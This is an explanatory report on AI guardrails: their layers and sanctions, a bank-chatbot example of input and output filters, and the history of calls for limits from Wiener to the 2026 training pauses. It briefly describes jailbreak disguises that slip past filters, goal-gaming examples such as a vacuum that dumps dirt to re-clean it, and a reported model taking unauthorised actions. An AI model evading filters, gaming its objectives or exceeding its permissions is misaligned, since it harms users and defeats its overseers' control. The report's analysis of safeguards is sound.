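# Safety guardrails for AI systems: what they are, who sets them, and the calls for them before 2023

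## What AI guardrails are and who sets them

AI guardrails are limits on what AI systems may do, how developers build them and who may use them. Some are software, such as a program that blocks chatbot answers explaining how to make a weapon. Others are written rules, such as laws, companies' terms of use and grant conditions. Researchers, companies, standards bodies and governments all write guardrails, but they differ greatly in their power to enforce them. A legislature can provide for fines and prison, while a group of academics can usually do little more than criticize those who ignore its rules.

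### Models, developers and deployers

Much of the current argument about guardrails concerns language models, which are programs that continue text by computing which words are likely to come next. A chatbot is a language model that a company has set up to hold a conversation. Its behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called weights, rather than on instructions that someone writes line by line. During training, a computer works through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the model's predictions. Developers then train the model further, often on people's ratings of its answers, partly so that it will refuse some requests.

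A developer therefore cannot delete a dangerous ability from a model the way a programmer deletes a line of code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an agenda from more than 100 contributors in 13 countries, still lists reliable "unlearning" of dangerous abilities as a research problem. Most guardrails leave the ability in the model and try to limit its use.

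The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer builds the model into a product or service. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT, but a shop or hospital that wants a chatbot usually pays to use another company's model. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) extends "frontier AI" to the agents and robots that companies build on such models.

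Some developers keep a model's weights on computers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. Others publish the weights, and anyone can then download, run and alter these open-weight models. According to the Singapore document, open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the ability, and their safeguards are fairly easy for users to remove.

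"AI agent" is a looser term. The Australian Government's *Terms and definitions* follows ISO, the international standards body, in defining it as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts to achieve goals. That definition is broad enough to include a thermostat. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* is closer to current usage, defining an agent as a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using tools and needing little human help. An agent that runs programs or changes files can do damage before anyone has read its output.

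### The narrow and the broad sense of the word

Engineers usually use "guardrail" in a quite specific sense. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) surveys defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety measures, and uses the term for a separate layer outside the model. This layer inspects the user's message before the model receives it, or the model's answer before the user sees it, and returns "allow" or "block". After a "block", a stock refusal replaces the answer. The layer doesn't change the model's weights, so a refusal that the model learned in training is not a guardrail under this definition, even though the user sees much the same sentence.

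*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) also describes a guardrail as a check on outputs, but one that verifies an AI's output before it can have any effect on the real world. This definition suits agents better, since an agent's output may be a payment or a command to another computer that no human reads.

Policy writers define guardrails more broadly. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (2025) includes technical, procedural and ethical boundaries. It covers early design choices, such as limits on the training data, as well as human oversight of the finished system. Writing for IBM in *What are AI guardrails?*, Krantz and Jonker (2025) sort guardrails into data, model, application and infrastructure layers, with a company's own governance underneath as a "zeroth" guardrail. IBM sells governance software and so benefits from a broad definition, but this usage is also common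 outside vendors.

Some lawyers use the word "guardrails" critically. In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) use it for prescriptive regulation, meaning rules that fix in advance what a company must do. They prefer "leashes", which are flexible, management-based rules that require a company to study and manage the risks of its own system while human overseers stay in control. Part of this disagreement is verbal, since a legal duty to manage one's risks is still a limit that a state places on a company, and most people who call for guardrails would be glad to have it. The substantive question is how much the law should leave to the company's judgement.

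The broad sense of "guardrails" was in use by May 2018, so it is not a recent extension of the engineers' term. Wired's *Tech Firms Move to Put Ethical Guard Rails Around AI* (2018) is an early documented use of the word for AI, though older ones may exist. The article described three measures, none of them a filter on a running model: an internal ethics board at Microsoft, a Facebook tool for measuring whether software performed differently for men and women, and a board of outside experts at Axon, the maker of the Taser. A year later, Santos (2019), in *Artificial intelligence needs guardrails*, compared AI with aspirin, which a regulator reviews before it is sold with a warning label. He wanted the makers of an AI system to specify its intended outcome and explain the consequences of its mistakes.

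In this report, a guardrail is any limit set to keep an AI system's behaviour, use or development within accepted bounds. The check that engineers put on a running model is called a filter.

### Kinds of guardrail and their sanctions

| Kind | Who writes it | What it binds | What happens to someone who breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on research | Researchers, funders, journals, conferences | The experiments scientists run and the results they publish | Usually criticism from colleagues; a funder can withhold money and a journal can refuse the paper |
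| Principles | Companies, professional bodies, governments, campaign groups | Those who adopt them, and then loosely | Bad publicity; as a rule no penalty |
| Release limits | The developer | Who gets a model, when, and in what form | The developer can cut off a user of a closed model; it cannot call back published weights |
| Limits in and around the model | Engineers at the developer and the deployer | The model's answers and actions | A refusal or a blocked action; repeated attempts can cost a user the account |
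| Company policies | Managers and lawyers at the developer and the deployer | Staff, business customers, users | Staff face discipline and customers lose access; a company that breaks its own policy often faces only criticism |
| Standards and audits | Standards bodies write the standard; auditors check against it | Organisations that adopt the standard, or that a contract or law obliges to follow it | A failed audit or a lost certificate, sometimes a lost contract |
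| Law | Legislatures, regulators, courts | Everyone within its scope | Fines, damages, orders to change or withdraw a product; prison for some crimes |

A guardrail that a company writes tends to bind the company's users more tightly than the company itself. *AI GOVERNANCE* (2026), a CIVICUS Lens interview with the researcher Caio Machado, discusses the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI says its systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account months before she killed eight people. Staff reviewed the account and banned it, but did not tell the police because the company judged that the activity fell short of its threshold for doing so. The ban was a weak sanction, since OpenAI found a second account of hers only after her name became public. OpenAI wrote, applied and later rewrote the threshold that limited its own conduct, and it now says that it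 would report the same activity. Machado objects that such pledges bind no competitor and give no independent body the power to review a decision or penalise a breach.

Published principles have the same weakness. The AI Now Institute's *The Google AI ethics board with actual power is still around* repeats the institute's 2018 judgement that it had not seen "strong oversight and accountability" behind technology companies' ethical commitments. The heads of several large AI companies signed an accord at the White House in September 2026, but it is voluntary too. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that President Trump called it "morally binding".

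A company that ignores its own promises can still be sued, because general law applies to AI companies as it does to anyone else. Canada has no binding AI law, yet OpenAI faces 38 lawsuits in a US federal court over its failure to warn the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, one of them from the government of British Columbia. Florida and eight other states have sued the company over alleged harm to young users and over its claims about ChatGPT's safety. Under general law, however, a court decides what the company should have done only after the harm has occurred, whereas a statute on AI can set the rule in advance.

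### One request to a bank's chatbot

Suppose a bank runs its customer-service chatbot on a language model rented from another company. A customer asks the chatbot for help getting into a neighbour's email account.

A filter probably checks the message first. The bank may have written this filter, bought it, or switched on one that the developer supplies, but the bank typically chooses how strict it should be. According to Krantz and Jonker, a more sensitive setting catches more bad requests but also flags more innocent ones. A filter that blocks anything about breaking into email will stop this customer, but it may also stop a customer who wants to know how a stranger got into her email.

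If the message passes, the model receives it together with the bank's standing instructions, which typically limit the model to discussing accounts, cards and loans. The model now refuses the request because it is off topic, not because it involves hacking, and would give the same reply to a customer who asked for a soup recipe.

Standing instructions are only text, and a clever prompt can sometimes override them. The developer also trained the model to decline certain kinds of requests, such as requests for help breaking into accounts. The bank had no part in choosing those requests and probably never saw the developer's detailed guidelines.

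Should the model answer all the same, a filter on its output can still replace the answer with a refusal. Wang and colleagues write the condition for a successful attack as a conjunction. In slightly simplified notation, with P for the customer's message and R for the model's answer, an attack on a system with an input filter succeeds when

Assess(P) = allow ∧ Judge(R) = True,

where Judge is True if the answer is harmful. The filter has to pass the message *and* the model has to give the harmful answer. For a filter on the output, R takes the place of P in the first term. Two checks are better than one, though how much better depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If the customer dresses the request up as a scene for a novel, the disguise that gets past the filter may well work on the model too.

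If the chatbot is an agent, the bank's engineers decide which tools it can use. If it can read balances and freeze cards but has no connection to a mail server, the worst it can do for this customer is give advice. Security engineers call this least privilege, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* lists it first among ten principles for managing agents.

The remaining rules penalize misuse but do not stop the conversation. Under its usage policy, the developer can suspend the bank's access to the model if it finds the bank's service helping people break into accounts. A customer who breaks the bank's terms may lose access to the chatbot. Legislators have also made it a crime to enter someone else's account without permission, whether or not a chatbot helped, through laws such as Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990.

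If the customer downloads an open-weight model from which someone has already removed the refusals, only the law still applies to him. There is no bank, no filter, and no developer who can close his account. If the bank ran an open-weight model on its own machines, it could alter the model as it liked, and Krantz and Jonker point out that it would take on more of the work of building safeguards.

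The risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, makes it "the joint responsibility of all AI actors" to decide whether AI is the right tool for a purpose and how to use it responsibly. The Singapore document likewise spreads responsibility for agents over developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, on the ground that none of them can make an agent safe alone. This fits the bank's case, since neither company controls every layer. But it also lets each company blame the other if the chatbot does help, unless a contract or a court settles who is responsible.

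### The years before 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within months people who had never read a paper on AI were arguing about what a chatbot should refuse to do. People who called for limits before then argued from weaker systems or from first principles, so their calls are a better test of whether anyone saw the problems coming.

- 1960: The mathematician Norbert Wiener warns in the journal *Science* that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.
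- 1976: Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argues in *Computer Power and Human Reason* that there are tasks people ought not to give to computers, even if computers could do them.
- 2009: A panel of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers, meets at Asilomar in California to discuss the long-term future of AI.
- 2015: AI researchers and others sign an open letter that asks for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial.
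- 2016: The White House holds four workshops on AI, and the legal scholar Matthew Scherer wants a government agency to certify AI programs as safe, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*. An engineers' association invites comments on a first version of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. Large technology companies found the Partnership on AI, whose work, as an IBM representative concedes to Selyukh (2016), will not stop rogue uses.
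- 2017: A second Asilomar meeting produces a statement that highly autonomous systems should have goals in line with human values, which Brookings' *How to address AI ethical dilemmas* quotes.
- 2018: Amnesty International, Access Now and other groups organise the Toronto Declaration, on machine learning and the duties of states.
- 2019: OpenAI holds back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then publishes it in steps.
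- 2021: The European Commission proposes the AI Act.
- 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.

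## Researchers' warnings and limits on their own work

Norbert Wiener's 1960 article, the earliest in that list, began as a lecture to a meeting of American scientists in Chicago in December 1959. Wiener taught mathematics at MIT and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He asked that people's understanding of their machines keep pace with the machines' performance, but he did not ask anyone to stop building computers. His request was difficult to meet, and nobody was in a position to enforce it.

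### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejects the common opinion that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that its makers can therefore always step in and change its course. His counterexample is a program that learns to play checkers (draughts). The simplest checkers programs give fixed weights to factors such as the value and mobility of the pieces, and pick the move with the highest total. A learning program stops from time to time to review past games and work out which weights would have best fitted the games that were won. Wiener reports that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs were markedly better than the people who had programmed them, and their tactics could be quite unforeseen.

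Wiener grants that people may in principle come to understand any machine they make, but machines work so fast that this understanding may come long after the task is finished, too late to prevent harm. An off switch does not help much, because the operator may lack the information he needs to decide when to use it. Wiener compares him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he cannot sense his body's position.

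Wiener also warns that a machine may be given the wrong goal. He thinks it quite likely that learning machines will one day decide when to press the button in a "push-button war". Engineers couldn't train such a machine on real wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to use a war game with rules for what counts as winning. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may secure "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything else, including national survival. His peacetime example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

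The bottle factory and the war machine each carry out a goal that somebody stated badly. Wiener's conclusion that people had better be sure of the purpose they put into a machine applies only where the machine acts so fast and irrevocably that people cannot interfere in time. A badly stated goal in a slow machine is usually just a nuisance, because someone notices and corrects it. The bottle factory fits Wiener's condition less well than the war machine does, since an owner who checked his warehouse weekly would catch the fault early.

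Wiener also makes a looser argument from slavery. He says that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but that complete intelligence and complete subservience are incompatible. He infers that as machines improve, people come closer to the domination by machines that the novelist Samuel Butler predicted in the nineteenth century. This argument relies on an analogy with human beings, who have interests of their own before anyone gives them an order. The argument from badly stated goals is stronger because it doesn't need that analogy.

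### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist at IBM, replied in *Science* that September. In the extracts on Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine "is not a genie", that it has no will, and that nothing comes out of it "which has not been put in", except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from them by rules the programmer specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

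His own research complicates this reply. A year earlier, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel had reported that a program could learn, in 8 or 10 hours of machine time, to play better than the person who wrote it. It started with the rules, a sense of direction and an incomplete list of features that might matter in a game. It was not given each feature's weight, or even whether the feature was good or bad. So the weights that made the program strong came out of it without Samuel having put them in. He could answer that he had put in the procedure that found them. That is true, but "put in" then means only that the programmer's instructions caused the result, which Wiener never disputed. Wiener's claim was that the programmer would not foresee the result or understand it in time.

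The checkers paper also bears on the question of goals. In slightly simplified notation, the program scores a position as

a·P + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …,

where P is its advantage in pieces and the f's are other features of the board. Learning can adjust the w's, but the programmer has to fix the sign of a, which tells the program that having more pieces than the opponent is good. Samuel notes that if he reversed that sign, the program would play to give its pieces away, and with learning it would only get better and better at doing so. He could cite this as proof that the purpose always comes from a person. It is just as much a working model of the bottle factory, because once the goal has the wrong sign, every gain in skill makes the outcome worse.

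Samuel had the stronger argument about whether machines had wills. His checkers program had none, and Wiener invited the objection by writing of masters and slaves. But Samuel's reply doesn't address Wiener's examples of the war machine and the bottle factory, which need no will, only a goal and the means to pursue it quickly.

For a long time Samuel seemed to be right anyway. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, judged that Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified". Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about old fears of new technology, likewise concludes that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. Samuel's 1981 judgement was a fair account of the harm computers had done by then, but it was less secure as a forecast. Samuel himself points out that Wiener had been complacent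 in 1952 because he believed computers would always be severely limited, and that Wiener could not have foreseen how fast and complex they would become. Later advances could prove Samuel wrong in the same way.

### Good, Weizenbaum and Joy

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, reasoned in a 1965 paper that a machine cleverer than any person could design still better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wanted people to build such a machine early because he thought human survival depended on it. His condition was that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control, but he did not say how to make it docile. Powell (2023) observes in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* that Good acknowledged the human race might become redundant, but that his paper was mainly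 about how to reach ultraintelligence.

In his 1976 book, Joseph Weizenbaum said scientists should refuse certain work. A decade earlier he had built ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning a user's own words back into questions. According to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024), he meant it as a platform for studying how people interpret what they read, and he was already asking how far people should believe what a machine tells them. By 1976 he opposed putting computers in roles that call for respect, understanding and love, such as a therapist's. He also opposed any project with irreversible side effects that nobody could fully foresee, and he included automatic speech recognition because he expected governments to use it for eavesdropping. His colleagues' reviews of the book were mostly hostile. Donald Michie, who ran machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, complained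 of "Weizenbaum's demagogy".

Michie had worried about the same subject himself. In 1972 he and nine other men, nearly all of them from computing, met on Lake Como in Italy to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. Powell, who worked from the archives, shows that they listed several dangers: a loss of control "through inability to understand complex systems", help for "political megalomaniacs" and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". They also sketched countermeasures, including state control of access to large databases. They then signed a conclusion that the field needed more time to develop, which did not commit them to any action.

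Powell calls the plea that it was too early "disingenuous", and links it partly to threats to the researchers' funding. A British government review was about to recommend moving money away from work like Michie's. This explains Michie's position better than that of John McCarthy, a founder of AI, who seems to have believed that AI would later help people see the consequences of their policies. With the machines of 1972, the group also had very little to halt. But people who say it is too early to act should set a later date to reconsider. Michie tried to arrange further meetings in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but could not find the money or the participants.

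Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed the most extensive limits. In an April 2000 essay in *Wired*, he urged scientists to give up whole lines of research in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He argued that the products might copy themselves, and that individuals could misuse them without the rare materials and large plants that nuclear weapons require. He suggested an oath for scientists and inspections modelled on arms control. A laboratory that gave up a technology alone would leave it to the others, so the proposal depended on an agreement that no institution was offering to negotiate.

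### The halt on recombinant DNA

Biologists had shown that a scientific field could pause its own research, at least briefly. In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, and his colleagues proposed joining DNA from a monkey virus to a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. This alarmed other scientists, who did not know what such recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, might do outside the laboratory. According to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), Berg organised a first meeting on laboratory hazards in January 1973, and the next year a committee he chaired published a letter calling for a halt until scientists understood the dangers better. The letter led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

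In February 1975 about 140 scientists, with a handful of lawyers and journalists, met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to work out how to end the halt. They sorted experiments by danger and set precautions for each level. Riskier experiments needed stronger physical barriers and a biological barrier, meaning bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so that a leak would not by itself cause an outbreak. They thought no precaution was good enough for some work, and Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* lists experiments with known carcinogens and with genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, a US government agency that funds medical research, made containment a condition of its grants, so a laboratory that ignored the rules could lose its funding.

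The scientists had mixed motives. Congress was preparing strict rules in case they failed to agree, and one participant called the guidelines "probably the fastest route towards the science we know". Many of the feared hazards later turned out to be exaggerated. This is a stronger criticism of the alarm than of the halt, which lasted about seven months and gave time to find out whether the hazards were real.

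Berg was cautious about how widely the method could be applied. Blue and Hogan report that he thought the 1975 meeting succeeded because it kept to plausible risks that technical experts could address. In 2008 he warned that once scientists from corporations dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" to use the method. At a reunion in 2000, attended by many of the original organisers, the participants had already agreed that the model, which AI researchers later borrowed, no longer suited biotechnology, where opinion had polarised and too many researchers had commercial interests.

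### The AAAI panel at Asilomar

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the AI association AAAI, convened a panel of prominent colleagues to consider AI's long-term future. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists Andrew Ng and Sebastian Thrun among them and dates the meeting to 21 and 22 February 2009. The location was a deliberate allusion to the biologists' 1975 meeting at Asilomar. Horvitz and Selman (2009) note in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the biologists had met during a moratorium, after a rapid series of discoveries, whereas AI had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress" that some AI researchers found disappointing.

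The panel was sceptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control, and suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Its members still agreed that more research on understanding and verifying the range of behaviours of complex systems would be valuable, so as to minimise unexpected outcomes. They had also looked at work on built-in controls resembling the laws of robotics in Isaac Asimov's fiction. Some panellists wanted researchers to define "intelligence explosion" better and to study how likely its different versions were. If the event still lacked a good definition and its likelihood still needed study, the panel had rather weak grounds for calling it improbable or for reassuring the public.

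A second subgroup dealt with nearer-term problems. It wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and uncertainties, and smooth transitions between automated and human control. It also imagined malicious software that would study its victims for a long time before acting. The members knew of no such attacks but recommended research on defences "in advance of evidence" of them, whereas the group on Lake Como had waited for a capability to exist before choosing precautions against it. The AAAI panel still did not ask anyone to give up any experiments.

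### The 2015 letter and Selman's objection to a ban

By 2015 many researchers were more concerned. That January the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before to reduce catastrophic risks from technology, held a conference in Puerto Rico. Attendees contributed to a research agenda, and an open letter based on it collected more than 8,000 signatures. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) set out the agenda in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. Like the AAAI panel, they put verification near its centre, but they are clearer than the panel about what verification can't do.

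A proof that a system is safe has the form φ ⇒ ψ: if the environment satisfies the assumptions φ, then the system's behaviour satisfies the requirements ψ. A system with a sound proof can still fail people, because the real world may not satisfy φ, or ψ may not be what anyone wants. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may be required to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt and clean it up again, indefinitely. The designer should have required a clean floor, but no proof can show this, because "beneficial" has no separate formal definition against which to check the requirement.

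The agenda treats validity, the problem of choosing the right requirements, separately from verification. It also covers control, summed up in the question "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?", and security against intruders. It cites Weld and Etzioni's 1994 remark that society will reject autonomous agents unless there is a credible way to make them safe.

The AAAI panel had thought the radical outcomes unlikely. Russell and colleagues reply that the chance of AI surpassing people at most mental tasks need only be non-negligible to justify some research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. A sceptic would therefore have to show that the chance is negligible, and experts' confident denials don't establish that. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance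 argument is a good case for a modest research budget, but it doesn't show which research would help, and it wouldn't justify stopping work, which is a far greater sacrifice than funding some research. Signatories of the letter gave their support without having to sacrifice anything, which probably helped it collect so many names.

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from the same period, the AAAI panel's co-chair, Selman, explains why he did not expect a ban like the 1975 one on DNA experiments to work for AI. Those experiments carried immediate risks for researchers and the population, and physical containment dealt with much of the danger. AI has no such obvious place for a barrier. Selman thought the field might agree to ban the development of lethal autonomous drones, but that restricting the underlying techniques would be much harder, because face recognition already existed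 and driverless cars and trading systems needed the same autonomous control. He thought it more promising for researchers to agree on safeguards inside AI systems: provable constraints on what a system does, or separate AI modules that "watch" it as it runs. The filters around present-day chatbots are a modest version of the second idea.

Selman's contrast holds for techniques, which any competent programmer can copy, but less well for the largest training runs of 2026. Those runs need buildings full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can afford. A limit on them can therefore apply to physical resources, as the biologists' rules did.

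### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 researchers, entrepreneurs and scholars to Asilomar, where they produced 23 principles. The principle on race avoidance reads: "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Under capability caution, the participants advised against "strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities", since there was no consensus about them. Under another principle, systems designed to improve or copy themselves in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number must be subject to "strict safety and control measures".

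The principle of capability caution has held up best. It directly corrected the confidence of 2009, and following it required only an open mind. Race avoidance required action, but the principles name nobody to detect cut corners or respond to them. Nearly 1,800 AI and robotics researchers signed, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. These three men's companies became rivals. The principle on self-improvement did not specify its "measures", and nine years later Amodei was trying to specify them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists among Amodei's proposals for legislation a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

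Blue and Hogan object to the whole procedure. The meeting was invitation-only, and prominent critics of the industry such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender were absent. They argue that when experts write the rules for their own work, regulators and the public can only react. They also note that Berg and his colleagues were publicly funded scientists, while many of those behind the 2017 principles stood to profit from AI. They think talk of distant catastrophe distracts from harms that automated systems already cause.

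The point about power is hard to answer, because in 1976 a public agency made its grants conditional on following the biologists' rules, and the AI principles had no such backing. The complaint about distraction is weaker, since several of the principles cover privacy, automated decisions in court and the sharing of profits. Concern about self-improving systems, which the document placed in its long-term section, has also since appeared in proposed laws.

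Berg's halt came before the meeting and gave it a deadline, whereas the Future of Life Institute called for a pause six years after its own meeting. In March 2023, it asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4, and more than 30,000 people signed the call. According to Harvard International Review, development appeared to speed up instead, and Elon Musk, one of the signatories, started his own AI company.

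### Training delays and capability limits in 2026

Companies began to halt some of their own training in the summer of 2026. Kahn (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

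The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 had no such trigger. His essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, followed one from September in which he had called for a slowdown (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights better against theft and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that more than 100 technical staff moved from work on making models more capable to projects such as alignment. The delay does not affect customers for now, because the current models stay on sale.

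*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That comparison measures how far the delay sets Anthropic back in a race, not how much later dangerous capabilities will arrive. The delay applies only to Anthropic, so a rival that keeps training could reach those capabilities first. Berg's committee had asked every laboratory to stop at once.

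OpenAI's proposal of the same day, by contrast, is meant to bind everyone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want the leading laboratories to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that each step up would require safeguards first. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and people become more capable. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reason, which is that even with perfectly aligned AI, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This resembles Wiener's concern, but Altman and Brockman go further than he did, saying they would rather never build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, than surrender human control of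 the future.

A shared limit needs a shared measure. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), it could rest partly on perplexity, which gauges how well a model predicts the next piece of text. For a text of N pieces,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were guessing among ten equally likely options. Better predictors score lower, so a cap on capability would be a floor under perplexity.

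A limit on perplexity is attractive because anyone with access to the model's probabilities and an agreed text can compute the number. But a limit on perplexity alone would miss gains from training by trial and reward, which may make a model much better at acting without making it any better at predicting text.

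## Published ethics principles and whether they change behaviour

Most published limits on AI are general statements such as "avoid harm", and readers have to work out what they require. Few are numbers that outsiders could compute, as a cap on perplexity would be. A committee typically drafts the principles, circulates them for comment and submits the final text to a governing body for a vote. Companies, governments and professional associations published dozens of these statements between 2016 and 2021, but people in computing had been writing codes of ethics for their own profession since the 1970s.

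### The ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), one of the largest professional associations in computing, adopted a code of ethics in 1972 and revised it in 1992 and 2018. *Making a Positive Impact*, published in Communications of the ACM, sets out the plan for the 2018 revision. ACM's council asked its ethics committee for an update, and the committee set up an international task force of experts on codes of ethics, law, public policy and philosophy. The task force was to publish several drafts, take comments from members and other interested people, and then recommend a text to the council. Members accept the code each time they renew.

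The ACM code of ethics (2018) makes the public good the "paramount consideration". It says computing professionals should take "extraordinary care" to identify and reduce the risks of machine learning systems, and should frequently reassess any system whose future risks nobody can reliably predict. That description fits language models fairly well, since developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. Professionals also have a duty to report signs of risk, and if their managers do nothing, it may be necessary to "blow the whistle". The code leaves individuals to judge how much risk justifies that step.

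Anyone can file a complaint against an ACM member. Under the enforcement procedures in place in 2022, penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment, through bans on attending conferences or publishing with ACM, to expulsion. If a case went to the full council, three quarters of the council's members had to vote for the penalty. These penalties matter much less to a company engineer than to an academic, who values being able to publish with ACM, because programmers rarely need a licence to work. The code also does not bind the engineer's employer. In 1992, ACM had changed the code's main function from monitoring members' behaviour to education.

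### Five rules for people who make robots

In September 2010 two British research councils, public funders of engineering and humanities research, held a retreat on robotics for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016) reprints the rules the group wrote there. The group started from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics but rejected them, partly because no robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm. More importantly, Asimov addressed his laws to robots, whereas the group held that responsibility always lies with people, so it wrote its rules for those who design, sell and use robots.

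Designers should not make robots solely or primarily to kill or harm people, "except in the interests of national security". Robots should comply with existing law, including privacy law, and should be as safe and secure as other products. Their makers should not use an illusion of emotions to exploit vulnerable users. People should be able to find out who is responsible for any robot, perhaps through a register like the one Britain keeps for cars.

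The group found the rule on emotions the hardest to word. It worried that an owner might grow attached to a toy robot and the manufacturer might then claim that the toy has needs that cost money. The same worry applies to a companion chatbot, even though it has no body. The group also went further than existing law by deleting a phrase that would have let manufacturers build "self defence" into a robot.

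Boden and colleagues call the rules a living document and "not intended as hard-and-fast laws", so the rules on their own oblige nobody. They gained a little more authority in 2016, when they became part of BS 8611, a British Standard on the ethical design of robots. *Reflections on the EPSRC Principles of Robotics* criticises them for lacking a clear but flexible definition of a robot. This is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because a register is of little use without a way to decide which machines belong on it.

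### The documents of 2016 to 2021

By early 2018 Jessica Fjeld of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center felt she was hearing about a new set of AI principles "every other day", she recalls in the center's *Jessica Fjeld on a New Berkman Klein Study of AI Ethical Principles* (2020). She wanted a way to assess them, and her team compared 36 documents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena searched more widely for *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines* (2019) and found 84, including the 2017 Asilomar principles. Of these, 88% had appeared after 2016. Companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and Britain together produced 34, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own.

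Some of the best-known texts came from much larger bodies than the robotics retreat. IEEE, the engineers' association, published a draft of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016, followed by a second version and then a first full edition in 2019. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group published guidelines in April 2019 based on respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability (roughly, that people can understand how a system reaches its results). In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. The recommendation involved many countries that had no part in the earlier texts.

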